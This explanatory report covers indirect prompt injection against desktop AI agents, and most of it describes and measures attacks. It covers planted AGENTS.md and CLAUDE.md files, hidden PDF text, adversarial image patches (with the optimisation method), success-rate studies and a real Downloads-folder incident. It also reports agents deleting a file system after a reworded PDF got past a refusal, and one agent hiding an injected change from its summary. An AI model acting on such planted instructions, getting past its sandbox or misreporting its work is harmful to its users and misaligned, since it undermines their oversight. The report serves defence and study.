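# Malicious files, clipboard content and cross-application action chains as attacks on desktop AI agents

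## How a desktop agent works and how outside content can redirect it

A desktop agent, often called a computer-use agent in research papers, is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. It may work through the screen, mouse and keyboard, or it may read files and run commands directly, and many products do both. A large language model, a program that takes in text and images and produces a continuation, decides what the agent does. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, files and permissions. Anthropic and OpenAI offer agents that operate a customer's own computer. Microsoft began previewing one in Windows in late 2025, and by November 2026 Google's Gemini could control Mac apps and edit files, as AppleInsider reported in *Gemini can now control Mac apps, but you still shouldn't let it* (2026).

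To be useful, a desktop agent has to read material its user did not write, such as invoices, web pages, emails and shared documents. The people who write this material can include instructions for the agent, and the agent sometimes follows them. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. On a desktop, it can start an action chain, which is a sequence of steps, often in several programs, where later steps depend on earlier ones.

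### Observing, reasoning, acting

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a manual for developers, describes the cycle. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model responds by requesting an action, such as taking a screenshot, clicking a certain point or typing text. The harness, not the model, performs the action and returns the result, which is an image after a screenshot and usually a short acknowledgement after a click. The model processes the result and requests another action, and the cycle repeats until the model responds with only text.

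*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides the same cycle into eight stages, including planning, execution and observation. The model chooses each step based on everything it has received so far, including the results of earlier steps, rather than following a sequence written in advance. Anyone who controls one of those results therefore has some influence over the next step.

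The model does not always check the screen between actions. Anthropic's current tool lets it request a short batch of actions, such as a click, some typing and then a screenshot. The harness runs them in order and stops at the first failure. Batches save a lot of time, but they also let a single turn complete a consequential action, so Anthropic tells developers who want human confirmation to require it before each action in the batch.

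Agents differ in what they observe. One that works from screenshots reads the text in an image of the screen and acts on positions in that image, so it can operate software that wasn't built for automation. One that works through file and shell tools receives the text of documents and the output of commands. These differences give attackers different openings. Text must be visible on the screen to appear in a screenshot, though a person may not notice it, while a file tool can also return text that the document never displays.

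Few products rely only on screenshots or only on text. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, first tries a dedicated connection to the service, then a shell command, then the browser, and controls the screen only for what those methods cannot reach. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* explains that the company's newer browser tool takes in both an image of a web page and the page's underlying structure. Within a single task, the same agent may therefore read one attacker's text from an image and another's directly as characters.

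### One context for the request and for everything else

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, a test of indirect prompt injection on a live machine, write the agent's situation at step $t$ as a context with four parts:

$$C_t = (C_{\text{sys-dev}},\; C_{\text{user}},\; C_{\text{agent},t},\; C_{\text{env},t})$$

The agent's context, $C_t$, has four parts: the developer's rules, the user's request, the agent's own history, and whatever has come back from the environment, such as files, emails and web pages. The harness combines these formally separate parts into a single model input, $x_t = \Gamma(C_t)$, and the model produces the next action from that input alone, $u_t = \Pi(x_t)$.

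A harness can label the parts of a model's input, and developers can train the model to respect the labels, but a label is just more input. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compares the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the database their own command separately from the field's contents, which it will then never execute. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. He thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully fix prompt injection.

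A model can ignore injected instructions most of the time even though no boundary forces it to. The five models that Zhao and colleagues tested carried out the attacker's goal in 10.7% to 29.6% of cases.

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content the agent will read, so that it follows them as if they came from its user. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's AI system to approve the CV. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) traces the early demonstrations of indirect injection to work by Greshake and colleagues in 2023. It calls the underlying fault an authority mismatch, in which the system follows instructions written by someone who has no right to direct it.

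### The confused deputy

Computer security called a program in this position a "confused deputy" long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there.

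Hardy could find no faulty line of code. He concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own and its user's, and had no way to indicate which one it was using. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and grant access to it. The compiler would then need a token from the user to write debugging output, and the user had none for the billing file.

A desktop agent is a confused deputy in the sense that it holds the user's authority and an outsider induces it to misuse that authority. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, say this is the original meaning of the term. The fit is inexact because, as *Silent Egress* (2026) points out, the classic deputy is unclear about whom it is serving, whereas the agent has one user and is unclear about what that user intended. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves the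 term for cases where the agent has access that the person asking lacks, such as when an employee asks it for salary records the employee may not open. Such cases rarely arise on a personal computer, where the agent usually acts with its user's own access.

Li and colleagues present the problem as the one that capabilities, Hardy's remedy, were invented to solve. David C replies, in effect, that a classic deputy can be cured but a language model is "inherently confusable". The two positions are closer than they sound. In the compiler, one piece of code wrote the statistics and another wrote the debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. In a model, the same computation produces clicks that serve the user and clicks that serve whoever wrote an invoice, so a programmer cannot give each its own authority. A harness can still withhold authority altogether, for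 example by denying the agent access to mail so that it cannot send any, even when confused.

### Three routes in

The carrier is whatever brings the attacker's content to the agent. On a desktop it can take three routes.

An agent reads some files, such as invoices, because its task requires them. It may also load a file that nobody asked it to read. Many coding agents look in whatever folder they open for an instruction file, a text file with a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and treat its contents as guidance. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes assistants that read and follow such a file automatically. An attacker who can get a file loaded this way does not need the user to mention it.

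Agents use the clipboard to copy text from one program and paste it into another. OpenAI's *Computer Use* lists clipboard state as something its Codex agent can work with, and Claude Code can request clipboard access as an extra permission. Pasting takes only a keystroke, so the text can move between programs without passing through the model. If the text does harm at its destination, the attacker did not need to persuade the model of anything. If the agent then reads the pasted text on the screen, the attack becomes an ordinary prompt injection.

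Content in one program, such as a chat window or web page, can lead the agent to change files, run commands or send messages in another. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) includes tests in which text on a web page directs an agent to read the user's local files and send their contents back to the web. Programs can also trigger actions in each other without the agent's help. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* warns that clicking a link in an email program may open Chrome even if the user never let Claude use Chrome. Anthropic can stop Claude from seeing that window but cannot stop the link from opening.

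An attack can use more than one of these.

### What a single login reaches

A malicious page may lead a chatbot to give a bad answer, but a desktop agent that reads it can also reach the user's files, terminal, mail and browser, because the user has already logged in to all of them. OpenAI advises people to sign in beforehand to the apps and services they want Codex to use, so that tasks run more smoothly, and cautions that websites may treat the agent's clicks and form submissions as the account holder's own. Anthropic states that no sandbox, or protective enclosure, separates Claude from the applications it operates on the user's screen. When Claude Code asks to use a terminal program, it describes this as equivalent to shell access, and for Finder, the Mac's file manager, it warns that the program can read or write any file.

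Vendors limit what desktop agents can reach. Codex and Claude ask before using each application. When using screen control, Codex cannot operate terminal programs, and Claude Code can view browsers but not click in them. Microsoft goes further by giving the agent its own account and desktop, with access to six of the user's personal folders (*Experimental Agentic Features*, 2025). But those folders include Downloads, where files from strangers arrive, and Documents, where people keep private files.

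Permission by application is also coarse. If a user gives the agent access to the mail program for a legitimate task, the agent can use the same access for a harmful one. Anthropic similarly notes that in the cloud version of Cowork, isolation limits where Claude's code runs but not what Claude reads or does through connected apps.

### An invented example

Suppose a bookkeeper asks a desktop agent to enter the week's supplier invoices in a spreadsheet and email each supplier a receipt. One invoice comes from an attacker posing as a supplier. The attacker has written a passage below the totals asking the agent for the firm's payroll file.

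| Step | What the agent does | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the invoice and reads it | The attacker's content enters the context |
| 2 | Chooses its next step and decides to look for the payroll file | The plan changes |
| 3 | Searches the Documents folder and opens the file | Private data enters the context; the attacker has nothing yet |
| 4 | Attaches the file to the receipt and sends it | The harm occurs |

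Step 4 is exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone not entitled to it. The attacker didn't steal a password or break into anything. The bookkeeper had a good reason to allow both file access and mail, and opening an invoice, finding a file and sending a message are all normal office work. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in its analysis of Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent.

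The mail server can't catch the attack either, because the login is valid and the message is well formed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) examines a similar invoice case that ends in a payment or data transfer. It finds that the last service in the chain can confirm who is calling but cannot detect that text in a document prompted the call.

### The attacker, and how researchers keep score

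Throughout, the attacker can place content where the agent will come across it but cannot alter the model, the harness or the user's request. This requires little access. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists web pages, emails, documents and database records as places where such content can sit, and anyone with the bookkeeper's email address could carry out the attack in the example above. Liao and colleagues assume a slightly more restricted attacker, who can write only where a website already lets visitors write.

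Such an attacker also has to guess what the user will ask for. Liao and colleagues handle this by fitting the injected text to its surroundings, so a forum thread about installing a program carries an attack on people installing that program. Their tests therefore cover cases in which the attacker guessed correctly, and the results show how agents respond to a well-matched attack, under conditions much worse than ordinary use.

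Studies often report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal was achieved, and an attempt rate, the share in which the agent began pursuing that goal, whether or not it finished. If the bookkeeper's agent searched for the payroll file but failed to find it, the case would count as an attempt but not a success. A wide gap between the two rates is weak evidence of safety, because the agent may only have lacked the skill to finish, which a more capable agent would have.

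Liao and colleagues measure success with scripts that check the outcome on the machine, and attempts with a second language model that reads the record of the run. They prefer scripts for success because injected text can also mislead the judging model, a problem that still affects the attempt rate. Zhao and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the injected content affected the run and the attacker's goal was met, which excludes cases where the goal was met by accident.

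Attack success rates from different studies are hard to compare. Liao and colleagues run each case three times and count the attack as successful if it works in any run. If an attack worked one time in five, and the runs were independent, this rule would give a rate of $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 49%.

The choice of test cases can matter even more. Of the 169 cases in *LivePI*, 150 are delivered by email, local documents and a public web post, 15 by group chat, and 4 by links to code repositories. All 15 group-chat attacks worked on every model. The lowest overall success rate, 10.7%, represents 18 successful attacks, 15 from group chat and only 3 from the other 154 cases. Without group chat, attacks on the most vulnerable model succeeded in 35 of 154 cases, or about 23%. Zhao and colleagues note that a harness may pass outside text to the model in a role meant for instructions, a problem they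 discuss for group chat in particular. If that happened here, much of the best model's failure rate is due to the harness.

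## Instructions hidden in documents and images

In October 2024, soon after Anthropic released a public test version of computer use for Claude, the security company HiddenLayer showed that a PDF could lead Claude to wipe the system it was running on. In *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use*, Martin (2024) asked Claude to open a PDF in his home folder and carry out the set-up instructions in it. The PDF also contained an instruction to delete every file on the system. Claude identified the command as dangerous and stopped. After Martin changed the document to get past this refusal and repeated the request, Claude deleted the whole file system. The deletion affected only a container, a small Linux system isolated from the rest of the machine, which Anthropic supplied for trying out the software.

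This demonstration proves that the attack is possible. It also shows that Claude's first refusal depended on how the attacker wrote the document, since the user's request and the attacker's goal stayed the same. It does not show how often the attack would work. Martin tested a single early release and does not say how many versions of the document he tried, and his article recommends a product that HiddenLayer sells for detecting such attacks. His request also helped the attacker, because he had told Claude to follow the PDF's instructions and Claude had to judge which of them he meant.

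### The shared to-do file

Zhao and colleagues measured success rates in *LivePI*, published in May 2026. On a rented Linux virtual machine, they tested OpenClaw, an agent that people can connect to their own files, mail and chat accounts. OpenClaw could run shell commands, browse the web, use test accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, and spend from a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. Before each run, a script restored the files of an invented user, including a budget, a bank statement and a wallet key. Because the accounts were live, the researchers could check whether an email had gone out or the firewall was off, instead of relying only on the agent's report.

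For local documents, the attacker's passage was placed in a to-do list like one a colleague might leave in a shared folder. It came after a few ordinary chores, such as checking links and drafting a status update. The user asked the agent to review the list, complete the items in order and write a short note when finished. The user named this file in the request, whereas a harness may load an instruction file without being asked.

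The attacker had one of five goals:

- find wallet files and email the findings to an outsider
- turn off the firewall and automatic security updates
- download a script and run it
- email a summary of the user's private inbox to an outsider
- make a small cryptocurrency payment

Zhao and colleagues presented each goal in ten ways, for instance as the last step of a checklist or as an action that reviewers had supposedly approved, which gave 50 cases. They picked the ten from a catalogue of 77 after pilot runs, so the wordings were probably stronger than average. The same 50 combinations also went out by email and in a public web post. Attack success rates varied widely by carrier:

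| Carrier | Cases per model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local documents | 50 | 0% | 12% | 30% | 34% | 50% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 12% | 20% | 6% |
| Public web post | 50 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Code repositories | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Zhao and colleagues traced the group-chat result to how OpenClaw's code assigns roles. The harness labels the contents of files, emails and web pages as tool results, but gives a message from any group member the same role as one from the owner. A developer could fix this without changing the model.

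The repository attacks instead used harmful code that ran when the agent installed or loaded the package, so the model did not have to accept any instruction from the attacker. The percentages are very rough because there were only four cases.

Among the other three carriers, attacks across the five models succeeded in 25% of document cases, 9% of email cases and 4% of web-post cases. The labels cannot explain this gap, because all three carriers reached the model as tool results, with the same goals and presentations. The user's request is a likely reason. Someone who says "complete the items in order" has told the agent to carry out the list, so one more item looks like part of the job. The email request was only to check five recent messages and reply. The web-post request also told the agent to follow steps, but these were for installing a programming language, where a payment or an inbox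 summary is out of place.

This explanation is an inference, because the request, the surrounding text and the channel all changed at once. Putting the same to-do list in an email would isolate the effect of the channel. Models may also treat a file on the user's own disk as more trustworthy than a stranger's web page.

Small differences between models may be due to chance, because each case ran only once. If the cases were independent, a model with 0 failures out of 50 could still have a true failure rate of about 6%. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro differ by only two cases on documents. The gap between Claude Opus 4.6, with no failures, and GLM-5, with 25, is far too large to be due to chance.

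Zhao and colleagues also reran the attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex with two checks in the harness: a filter on incoming text and a set of rules that could block a tool call or send it to a person. No attack reached its goal. The rules interrupted 9 of 899 tool calls during ordinary work. But the researchers wrote the rules with these attacks in mind, and they warn against treating the result as evidence of general protection.

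### Newer models and bigger folders

All five of those models now have successors. *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, October 2026) tested 12 newer models on finance, consulting and legal tasks in shared workspaces of 115 to 328 files. The attacker is a colleague or collaborator who can add material to the workspace but does not know which files the agent will open. The study therefore measured both attack success and exposure, the share of runs in which the agent read the planted text.

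When text was planted in files, emails, chats and calendar entries, agents read it in 89% of cases on average and carried out the attacker's goal in 23%. Attack success varied widely by model. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never carried out the goal in 30 cases each, though each read the planted text in at least 80% of them. Claude Opus 5 carried it out in 7% of cases and GLM 5.3 Flash in 67%. These results show that models can resist planted text well, at least when the attacks do not adapt to the model.

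Creating a new file worked better for the attacker than altering an existing one. On the two models tested, a new file with a name that suited the task succeeded in 50% and 75% of cases. Inserting the text into a file the agent had opened on an earlier run succeeded in only 0% and 10%, even though this attacker knew the user's whole request. Agents often read only part of a long document, which explains some of the difference. But the attack usually failed even when the agent read the inserted text, perhaps because an attacker who writes the whole file can include a plausible reason for the instruction.

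Agents often refused to email secrets to an outsider, but treated putting a passphrase in a shared folder as routine, even when an unauthorised colleague could open it.

Resistance to planted text did not carry over to programs. In another set of cases, the user asked the agent to run a helper script that the attacker had replaced. GPT-6 Astra, which had resisted all the planted text, carried out the harmful action in 15 of 15 cases where the script needed no further information. Opus 5 did so in 2 of 15, and the average was 84%. Attacks succeeded least often with scripts in readable Python, which an agent can inspect first, and more often with compiled programs, which are hard to inspect. This fits the repository results in *LivePI*. The user has authorised running the file, and the harmful action is in code that the agent may never read.

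### How a picture can carry a command

An attacker can also use an image with no readable words to manipulate an agent that works from screenshots. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) calls such an image a malicious image patch. These patches exploit a long-known weakness of image-recognition systems, in which small, calculated changes to many pixels can change the system's output while the picture looks much the same to a person.

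The attacker first decides exactly what the model should output. This is a short program, in the format that the harness turns into mouse and keyboard actions. The attacker then searches for pixel changes that make this output likely. Leaving out some details of how the harness prepares the screenshot, the search solves

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(p,\, s+\delta),\; y\big), \qquad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \text{ in the patch},\quad \delta_i = 0 \text{ elsewhere}$$

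Here $s$ is the screenshot, $\delta$ the change to it, $p$ the text the model receives with the screenshot, $f_\theta$ the model and $y$ the output the attacker wants. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the model is unlikely to produce $y$. The limit $\epsilon$ keeps each change small.

At each step, the attacker calculates how a slight change to each pixel in the patch would affect the loss, and adjusts the pixel values to reduce it. This calculation requires the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The attacker then rounds the pixels to valid colour values and repeats the process until the model gives every token of $y$ a probability above 99%. When the agent later takes a screenshot that includes the patch, the model tends to produce the attacker's program instead of the next step of the user's task, and the harness runs that program like any other action.

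The patch also has to work after the harness processes the screenshot. Many agents shrink the screenshot before the model receives it, and some use a screen parser, a program that draws numbered boxes around clickable items. Aichberger and colleagues accounted for the shrinking when they computed the patch, and they placed it in a region where the parser drew no boxes.

A desktop wallpaper is a good carrier for hidden instructions because it can appear in many screenshots, whatever the user has asked the agent to do. It works only while no window or icon covers the altered patch. A picture on social media stays in view for less time but can reach many strangers' agents. In interviews for Scientific American's *The New Frontier of AI Hacking*, the researchers described an altered picture that would make an agent repost it, spreading it to other users. They did not test this, and as of 2025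 the magazine knew of no attack with such images outside experiments.

### What transfers and what does not

Aichberger and colleagues tested both carriers on a Windows agent using Llama 3.2 Vision models, whose weights Meta has published. The patch covered about a seventh of the screen. The attacker's goals were to exhaust the computer's memory and to open a pornographic website. An attack counted as successful only if the model's output exactly matched the attacker's program.

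Patches made for one request and one screenshot always worked on that pair. When the model was set to always pick its most likely next token, they worked on new requests 57% to 100% of the time. They never worked on new screenshots, even when only the icon positions or the other posts in the feed differed.

The researchers then trained patches on every combination of 12 requests and 12 screenshots. On requests and screenshots not used in training, these patches worked 100% of the time with sampling off and 75% to 90% of the time with full sampling. With a different screen parser, success fell to between 40% and 98% with sampling off. In another test, the agent started at an empty desktop and had to navigate to the social media site, which took up to ten steps. The patches worked 42% to 67% of the time in this test on screenshots not used in training, with sampling off.

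Making a patch work on another model was much harder. A patch made for three Llama models together worked on them more than 90% of the time, including on new requests and screenshots, but failed on a fourth model from the same Llama 3.2 family. An attacker can therefore target several models by including each one when computing the patch, but cannot count on it working on any others.

Aichberger and colleagues reply that scale could make up for this. If hundreds of millions of people used such agents, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers. That rate is an illustration, and nobody has measured how often a patch in circulation would appear in the right part of the screen for an agent running a matching model.

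### From model output to a changed system

A model can output a harmful command without any harm following, because the harness must recognise the output as an action and the action must work. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, counted how many attacks got through each stage. They placed patches of 700 by 500 pixels on two kinds of web page under their control, a software project page and a copy of a Chinese technical blog. They then gave agents harmless tasks, such as recording which version of Python the machine had. The attacker's 15 goals included copying a private key, altering a settings file and stopping a service. With two pages and four harmless tasks, this made 120 cases for each of five small open models:

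| Model | Output contained the attacker's text | Harness accepted the action | System changed as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 107 | 80 | 67 |
| Aguvis-7B | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85 | 52 | 17 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 95 | 60 | 8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 120 | 30 | 0 |
| All (600 cases) | 507 | 282 | 122 |

Overall, 84.5% of cases reached the model's output, 47.0% became an action and 20.3% changed the system. Measuring only the model's output would have given a rate about four times as high as the rate of system changes. It would also have ranked UI-TARS as the most vulnerable model, although none of its cases changed the system.

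When agents attempted an attack but failed to complete it, the cause was usually a lack of skill rather than any security measure. Aguvis often wrapped the command in explanation or left it incomplete. EvoCUA kept inspecting the page without acting. UI-TARS clicked in the wrong places and drifted between tasks. A more skilful agent might have finished more of the attacks.

Some of the loss between the first two columns may also come simply from the browser changing the picture, for example by cropping or compressing it. In places, Liu and colleagues describe the first count as an offline measure, taken before the patch went onto a web page.

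The test conditions favoured the attacker. Liu and colleagues attacked the same model they had used to make each patch. All four harmless tasks already required the agent to open a terminal, so the attack only had to change what the agent typed there. Success also depended on the patch's position. In a separate check, a patch produced the attacker's text in 11 of 12 trials at the spot it was made for, and in none of 96 trials at eight other positions around it. An attacker on a real site would have to predict the page layout and the user's window as well as the model. Aichberger and colleagues also kept their patches fixed at the centre of the wallpaper or in the first post of the feed.

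### Comparing text and image carriers

Text attacks require much less of the attacker. In *LivePI*, the attacker who wrote the to-do list needed a place to put it and a rough idea of what the user would ask, but no knowledge of the model. That idea can be vague. When Yang and colleagues withheld the few task keywords their attacker normally had, success rates on four models changed by no more than 15 percentage points, and rose on one of them.

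Optimising a patch against a model requires that model's weights, which companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep secret for their main models. An attacker could instead optimise a patch on an open model and try it on a secret one. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested two existing methods of this kind, and neither succeeded on any model.

Chen and colleagues had far more success with a picture containing a short line of readable text. Their attacker could not see the model's weights but could send it pictures and revise the wording after each response. This led GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to each request a harmful action in at least 47% of cases, compared with at most 18% for earlier methods that wrote instructions into pictures. Keeping the weights secret therefore protects a model much better against optimised pixels than against words in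 a picture.

Models still follow injected instructions less often when they appear in images than when they appear as text. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same injected instructions in both forms. In one of their tests, GPT-5.4 mini followed 75% of the attacks as text and none as images, while Grok 4.3 followed 100% as text and 64% as images. GPT-5.5 followed none in either form. When attackers tailored their wording to each form, GPT-5.4 mini's rate rose to 17.8% for images and 100% for text.

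Zhang and colleagues think the difference comes from training, because developers teach models to follow instructions mostly through text and treat images as things to describe. Their evidence is that the difference is largely absent before this training and shrinks after further training on harmless instructions shown as images. Their comparison does not cover optimised patches, which do not depend on the model reading anything.

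Whether a person would notice the instruction depends on how the attacker hides it. Anyone who opened the to-do file in *LivePI* could have read the attacker's passage, though people delegate such lists partly to avoid reading them. A PDF can hide the text completely. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave Claude and Codex an algebra quiz with five visible questions and a sixth that software could extract but a reader could not see. Both solved all six, even though they detected something odd about the document. The extra question was harmless, so the test shows only that invisible text can change the task.

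Anyone who looks closely can see text in an image, but Aichberger and colleagues describe their patches as looking benign to the human eye. Liu and colleagues allowed each colour value to shift by up to about an eighth of its range, which could appear as grain but would not reveal what the image does. The finished work may not show signs of the attack either. In one of their successful cases, the agent copied the file the attacker wanted and then returned to the user's task.

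A filter that searches text for suspicious instructions can miss an attack even when the instructions are text rather than an image. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, tested Meta's PromptGuard filter on text extracted from 973 PDFs with hidden instructions, and it caught about 25% of them. Extraction discards the strongest evidence of an attack, that the words were off the page, tiny or the same colour as the background. A detector that also examined the structure of each PDF caught 971, with 78 false alarms among 1,946 harmless files. However, Thienpreecha and Subramanian generated all the PDFs themselves, and the detector did worse than chance at ranking files that used one hiding method absent from its training data.

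A text filter can examine words in an image only if other software first converts them to text, and an optimised patch contains no words to convert. Many desktop agents take in both extracted text and screenshots, so filtering only one leaves the other open to attack.

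## The instruction file found in a Downloads folder, October 2026

An instruction file can reach an agent without the user mentioning it, unlike the to-do list in *LivePI*. On 22 October 2026, Forever Security, which sells software for monitoring AI agents, reported finding an attacker's instruction file on a customer's computer.

The company's software had stopped a coding agent mid-session from installing function-color, a known malicious package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Such blocks are common, but Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, the company's researchers, traced this instruction to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder rather than to a code project or another package. The agent had started its session in that folder, according to KIberblick's German trade report *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026).

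The file, written for OpenAI's Codex, was about 13 kilobytes long and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* explains that text near the end of the file described the installation as setting up tools before starting the user's task.

The package belonged to a campaign that went unnoticed for about two years, until security companies CloudSEK and Checkmarx documented it. npm has since removed the package. Security engineer Marc David notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (2026) that the campaign delivers malware to Windows systems. But the planted file relied on a macOS component to start the installation, so it is unclear how much harm the package would have done on a machine where the file's instructions worked.

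Forever Security stopped the installation before any code ran, but it could not find out how the file got into the folder. In its executive summary, the company warns that a website can quietly place such a file on an employee's computer, and says it caught this on a real customer's machine. It caught the file and the attempted installation, but nobody saw a website deliver the file.

A colleague could also have sent the file in an archive, or software already on the machine could have written it. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, from April 2026, describes a compromised code library that checked whether it was running under Codex and, if so, wrote an AGENTS.md file. Codex followed the file's instructions, adding a delay to the user's program and leaving the change out of its summary.

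### Two ordinary behaviours

Weizman and Samet blame a combination of two behaviours that are harmless separately. Coding agents obey instruction files in the folder where they work, and web pages can save files to the Downloads folder.

OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, as of May 2026, describes how Codex loads instruction files. Before doing any work, Codex looks for an instruction file in the user's settings folder. It then checks each folder from the top of the current project down to the one where the session started. If it finds no project, as would be usual in Downloads, it checks only the current folder. It joins the files in that order, up to a default limit of 32 kilobytes, and later files override earlier ones.

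The planted file was well within that limit, and because it was in the current folder, it took precedence over the user's own standing instructions. OpenAI's sample instructions include one for Codex to ask for confirmation before adding new packages that a product will depend on. Adopting it would have given the user little protection, because a file in Downloads could contain the opposite instruction and would come later in the combined text.

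According to Anthropic, Claude Code reads its instruction file, CLAUDE.md, at the start of every session. Since September 2026 it has also read AGENTS.md where there is no CLAUDE.md. KIberblick notes that Claude Code also looks in the folders above the working folder, so a file in Downloads can affect a session started in a subfolder. A personal CLAUDE.md in the user's settings does not prevent this.

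*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) states that agents follow an instruction file as though it came from the user. As with OpenClaw's group chats, the harness gives outside text authority that its writer should not have.

The second, older behaviour is that a web page can start a download without a click and set the file's name and contents. Marc David recounts that reporters at BleepingComputer, a security news site, tried Forever Security's demonstration page and received an AGENTS.md file containing harmless text. Chrome, Edge and Firefox save such a file without asking by default, though they show a notification. Brave asked for approval first. The reporters' test therefore confirms the download step independently, but the company's success rates have no outside confirmation.

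### Why a text file escapes the usual checks

Operating systems protect people from downloaded programs by refusing to run them until the user approves. A text file doesn't run, so it doesn't trigger this check. For a long time no check was needed, because the text could do no harm until a person read it and acted on it.

When Codex opens a planted AGENTS.md, the only program running is Codex, which the user installed and approved long before. The operating system treats this as a trusted program reading text. The decision to act on the text happens inside the model, where the operating system has no checks.

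The attack also requires someone to start an agent in the Downloads folder. Weizman told BleepingComputer that people do this to tidy the folder or work on something they have just downloaded. Forever Security reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent there. It also reports that about a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser, so an agent could visit the attacker's page itself while nobody is watching for a download notification. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code*, a secondary report, states that customers' machines had started more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions in Downloads.

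These numbers are a poor measure of how many people are at risk. The customers appear to be companies, so a whole firm might be counted because one employee once opened an agent in Downloads. There is no total to compare the 1,300 sessions with. Companies that buy monitoring for AI agents also probably use agents more than most, so they are not a random sample.

The company's summary for executives adds to the difficulty by describing the half as the share of companies with employees running these assistants at all, without mentioning Downloads. If both statements are correct, nearly every company that used the assistants also used them in Downloads. In the summary, the company also says that all of those employees who use a browser are exposed, although the demonstrated attack works only on someone who starts an agent in the affected folder.

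### What the researchers rebuilt

Weizman and Samet then tested whether the whole attack could work. They ran the customer's file against Codex and wrote a different file for Claude Code.

| | Customer's computer | Codex test | Claude Code test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the file | Unknown | The same unknown author | The researchers |
| What the file asked for | A settings change and a malicious package | The same, mostly with a harmless program in place of the package | A settings change that sent the agent's traffic to another server |
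| Result | Blocked before any code ran | The program ran in more than 90% of attempts | The agent changed the settings in about half of attempts |

In the Codex test, the researchers opened the agent in the Downloads folder of an isolated virtual machine and gave it a task. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that, whatever the task was, Codex first changed its own settings and then installed the package. The change registered an outside tool server, a program that gives an agent extra functions. Codex starts such servers automatically, and starting this one triggered the installation. The attack also bypassed the sandbox that would normally have blocked the download.

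Those settings apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session, in any folder, would run the attacker's command. Deleting the AGENTS.md file would not undo the change.

The researchers write that Codex "ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts". Most of those attempts used a stand-in that only opened a calculator, and the real package ran once. The rate therefore shows how readily Codex followed the document, but it is weaker evidence of how often Codex would run the real package, which a model might recognise as malicious and refuse.

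The number of attempts also matters, but neither KIberblick nor *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* reports it. Ten successes in 11 attempts would justify "more than 90%", but would also fit a true rate of about 59%. With 190 successes in 200 attempts, the true rate would almost certainly be above 90%. In either case, Codex followed the file often enough for an attacker to rely on it.

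The file worked partly because it was long and dull. Markovic says Codex refuses a short request to install a package, but it accepted the same step inside a long document about engineering practice. Wording also made the difference between refusal and compliance in HiddenLayer's PDF test.

The researchers wrote a CLAUDE.md file for Claude Code, inspired by the attacker's. Nobody has found the researchers' file on a customer's machine. It contained instructions to make a small settings change, described as connecting to a company's internal gateway. The change redirected Claude Code's requests from Anthropic's model to the researchers' server. Each request carries a login token, a digital key that keeps the user signed in. The researchers used a captured token to access Anthropic's real service as the user, taking over the account without installing any malware.

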